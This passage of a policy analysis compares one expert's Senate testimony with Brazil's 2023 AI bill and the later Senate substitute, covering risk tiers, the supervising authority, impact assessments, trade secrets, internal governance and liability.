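|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels and prohibited uses | Arts. 13–18 | Arts. 13, 14 and 16 | Goes further |
| Supervising authority | Arts. 32–35 | Arts. 46 and 47 | Matches |
| Documentation and impact assessment | Arts. 13, 19, 20 and 22–26 | Art. 30 | Goes further for high-risk systems, falls short for others |
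| Trade secrets | Arts. 8, 20, 26 and 43 | Art. 6 | Matches on the authority, goes further for affected people |
| Internal governance | Arts. 19, 20 and 30 | Chapter IV (June 2024 draft) | Goes further on general duties, falls short on ethics committees |
| Effect of precautions | Arts. 27, 28, 30 and 36 | Art. 50 (sanctions) | Matches on sanctions, only partly on liability |

### Risk levels and prohibited uses

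Pacheco da Silva wanted an authority to define the levels of risk, but the 2023 text defines them in the law itself. It bans systems that lead people into harmful behavior by using subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people. It also bans illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public bodies, and restricts live biometric identification by police in public places. Police would need a specific federal law and a judge's authorization, and could use it only when investigating crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, when looking for victims or missing people, or when a crime is in progress.

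Below the banned uses, the bill lists 14 high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring, health care and border control. The authority can add to both lists, but only after consulting the public and any sector regulator and studying the likely impact of the change. This gives the authority less freedom than Pacheco da Silva had proposed.

His idea of unacceptable risk also differed from the bill's. He described systems that were not ready to enter the market, which suggests that a better version might be admitted later. The bill mostly prohibits systems because of their purpose or their effects on people, so more testing would not make a social scoring system legal if the scoring itself was illegitimate.

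Gomes added an explicit ban on AI systems intended to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. He also removed AI used by internet platforms from the high-risk list, arguing that the category was too vague and that the law must not affect freedom of expression. He kept the list open to additions, because a fixed one would go out of date and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. Regulators would have to give reasons for each addition.

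### The supervising authority

The 2023 text requires the federal government to designate a public body to enforce the law, which matches the position Pacheco da Silva had reached by the end of the hearing. This body would issue general rules and coordinate with sector regulators. It could also approve companies' codes of conduct and set requirements for impact assessments. These powers would let it validate private methods and make companies' results comparable, as he wanted.

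The authority could also set different conditions for small companies and startups, which he had not proposed.

The Senate's substitute creates a national system for AI regulation supervised by the ANPD (Brasil de Fato, 2024), which is close to one of the options in CEPI's joint paper. Under the substitute, sector regulators keep their own areas, and the central authority covers activities with no regulator.

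Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus objected that this concentrated too much power in one body. Gomes clarified in response that the central authority would only fill gaps. He also refused to give business confederations seats in the system, because it was meant to coordinate public bodies rather than represent interest groups. The argument continued after the vote. When Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a data protection organization, proposed changes to the bill, it gave more pages to the regulatory system than to any other topic.

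### Documentation and impact assessment

For high-risk systems, the 2023 text covers most of the records Pacheco da Silva had asked for. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so the small lender in the earlier example would have to prepare technical documentation before using its model and keep the documentation up to date. It would also have to record how the system worked and the decisions made in building it, test its accuracy, log its operation automatically, and check whether the data represented some groups poorly.

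It would also need an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the harm the system could do and the measures taken to prevent it. The assessors must have the necessary expertise and be able to work independently, and the authority can require outside assessors in some cases. The lender would share the assessment with the authority, publish its conclusions and keep it updated while the system was in use. Pacheco da Silva had asked only for internal reports with restricted circulation. The updates partly address Nina da Hora's point about unexpected uses.

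However, he did not limit the records he proposed to high-risk systems. The 2023 text requires much less for other systems. Every supplier must preliminarily assess its system's risk before release and keep a record of the result, even if the risk is low.

Gomes wanted to encourage economic freedom, so he turned this preliminary assessment from a duty into a good practice and removed what he called excessive demands from the impact assessment. The change goes against Pacheco da Silva's argument that new companies need a legal duty. A company that skips the preliminary assessment may have no record of why it considered its system safe.

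Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, made the best case against heavy documentation at a Senate hearing on 2 July 2024. He said that AI systems may change daily or more often, and that their users change too, so continuous assessment could cost more than the system itself. The June draft included a ten-year guarantee, and he asked which version of a system it was supposed to cover.

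Paula Guedes, who spoke for a coalition of digital rights groups, thought the costs would be modest. According to Senado Federal's transcript, she cited a European Commission study of the EU's AI law, which estimated that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. For those, she said, the extra cost would be close to zero in sectors that already had similar duties and 5% to 10% in the others. These European estimates concern a different law, so they are weak evidence about a Brazilian startup with five employees, but they do suggest that Meira's worst case would affect a minority of systems.

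The 2023 text also does little for the smaller companies that Rodolfo Avelino expected to rent AI rather than build it. It places the same documentation duty on those who supply a high-risk system and those who use it. Gomes's substitute would partly fix this by requiring developers of general-purpose and generative AI that poses systemic risk to give technical documentation and clear instructions to the companies that build on their systems. Providers of smaller models would not have this duty.

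### Trade secrets

The 2023 text comes close to the limited disclosure to the authority that Pacheco da Silva preferred. The impact assessment covers the system's logic, the tests and the measures against discrimination, and no article requires a company to hand over its complete model. Trade secrets stay protected when companies publish their conclusions or the authority puts them in its public database. But the bill has no specific safeguards against leaks from the authority, and leaks were his main worry.

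The bill would do more for the people affected than he proposed. Under article 8, the woman who was refused a loan could ask for the main factors behind the decision, the data and their source, the criteria and, "when appropriate", their weight. The lender would have to answer in language she could understand within 15 days, a deadline that could be extended once.

Article 8 has no exception for trade secrets, unlike the LGPD rule that Juliano Maranhão had asked about. But article 20, which requires companies to provide information for interpreting the results of high-risk systems, does protect trade secrets. If she relied on article 8 to demand the weight given to her postcode and the lender relied on article 20 to withhold it, a court might have to decide.

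In the Senate, Mecias de Jesus proposed that trade secrets, technical feasibility and several other criteria should limit the rights of people affected by high-risk systems. Gomes rejected this because he considered the text already balanced, but the text still protected secrets. Meira had noticed that the June 2024 draft protected intellectual property every time it mentioned explainability. He thought the conflict between the two remained unresolved, because explaining how a system weighs its data reveals part of how it works, and nobody had settled what counted as intellectual property.

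### Internal governance

At the hearing, Pacheco da Silva proposed that the law encourage ethics committees and similar bodies. The 2023 text requires every supplier and professional user of AI to have governance structures and internal processes, whatever the system's risk. These must cover transparency, data management, privacy and security. Suppliers and professional users of high-risk systems must also have an inclusive development team, which matches his proposal on diversity.

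The bill's text does not mention ethics committees, so it requires much less than CEPI's joint paper, which would make them compulsory. Codes of good practice and governance programs adapted to a company's size are voluntary. A company could therefore comply by giving the work to its legal and engineering departments.

The June 2024 draft of the substitute kept the same two-level structure, with general governance duties and stricter ones for high-risk systems. Guedes counted this among its strengths.

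### How precautions affect liability and sanctions

Pacheco da Silva had left open whether a developer's precautions should reduce compensation, fines or both. The 2023 text treats the two separately.

The authority can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction. In setting the penalty, it must consider the company's good faith, how quickly it corrected the problem, and its internal procedures for reducing risk, including impact assessments. Following a voluntary code also counts in the company's favor, so these rules provide the financial incentive he had asked for.

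The rules on compensation depend on the system's level of risk. For high-risk systems, the supplier or user is liable even without fault, to the extent that it contributed to the harm. If the lender's model discriminated against the woman, good records might reduce the lender's fine but would not excuse it from compensating her. For systems below that level, the company is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. A company that had carefully tested a translation tool could use records of those tests in its defense.

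The incentive he proposes is therefore weakest for compensation in high-risk cases, where the harm is likely to be greatest. There is good reason for this, because the victim suffers the same loss however careful the company was, and the company is usually better able to bear it. The joint paper had taken this view for all AI. The 2023 text still allows a defense based on fault for lower-risk systems, so it is a compromise between the paper and his testimony.

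Mecias de Jesus also proposed amending the sanctions in the substitute, partly to stop authorities from combining penalties for the same conduct. Gomes rejected the amendment.

### His work after the testimony

The testimony predates the bill, so it can't show what Pacheco da Silva thinks of either version. The joint paper of June 2022 and the 2023 essay collection on AI governance both carry his name, but they are collective works, so they are weak evidence of any change in his views.

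He was not among the announced speakers at the Senate's hearing of 2 July 2024. The Senate also does not list him among the five speakers at the 4 September hearing on self-regulation and good practices. Those speakers included representatives of a technology trade association in Washington and of Brazil's National Confederation of Industry.
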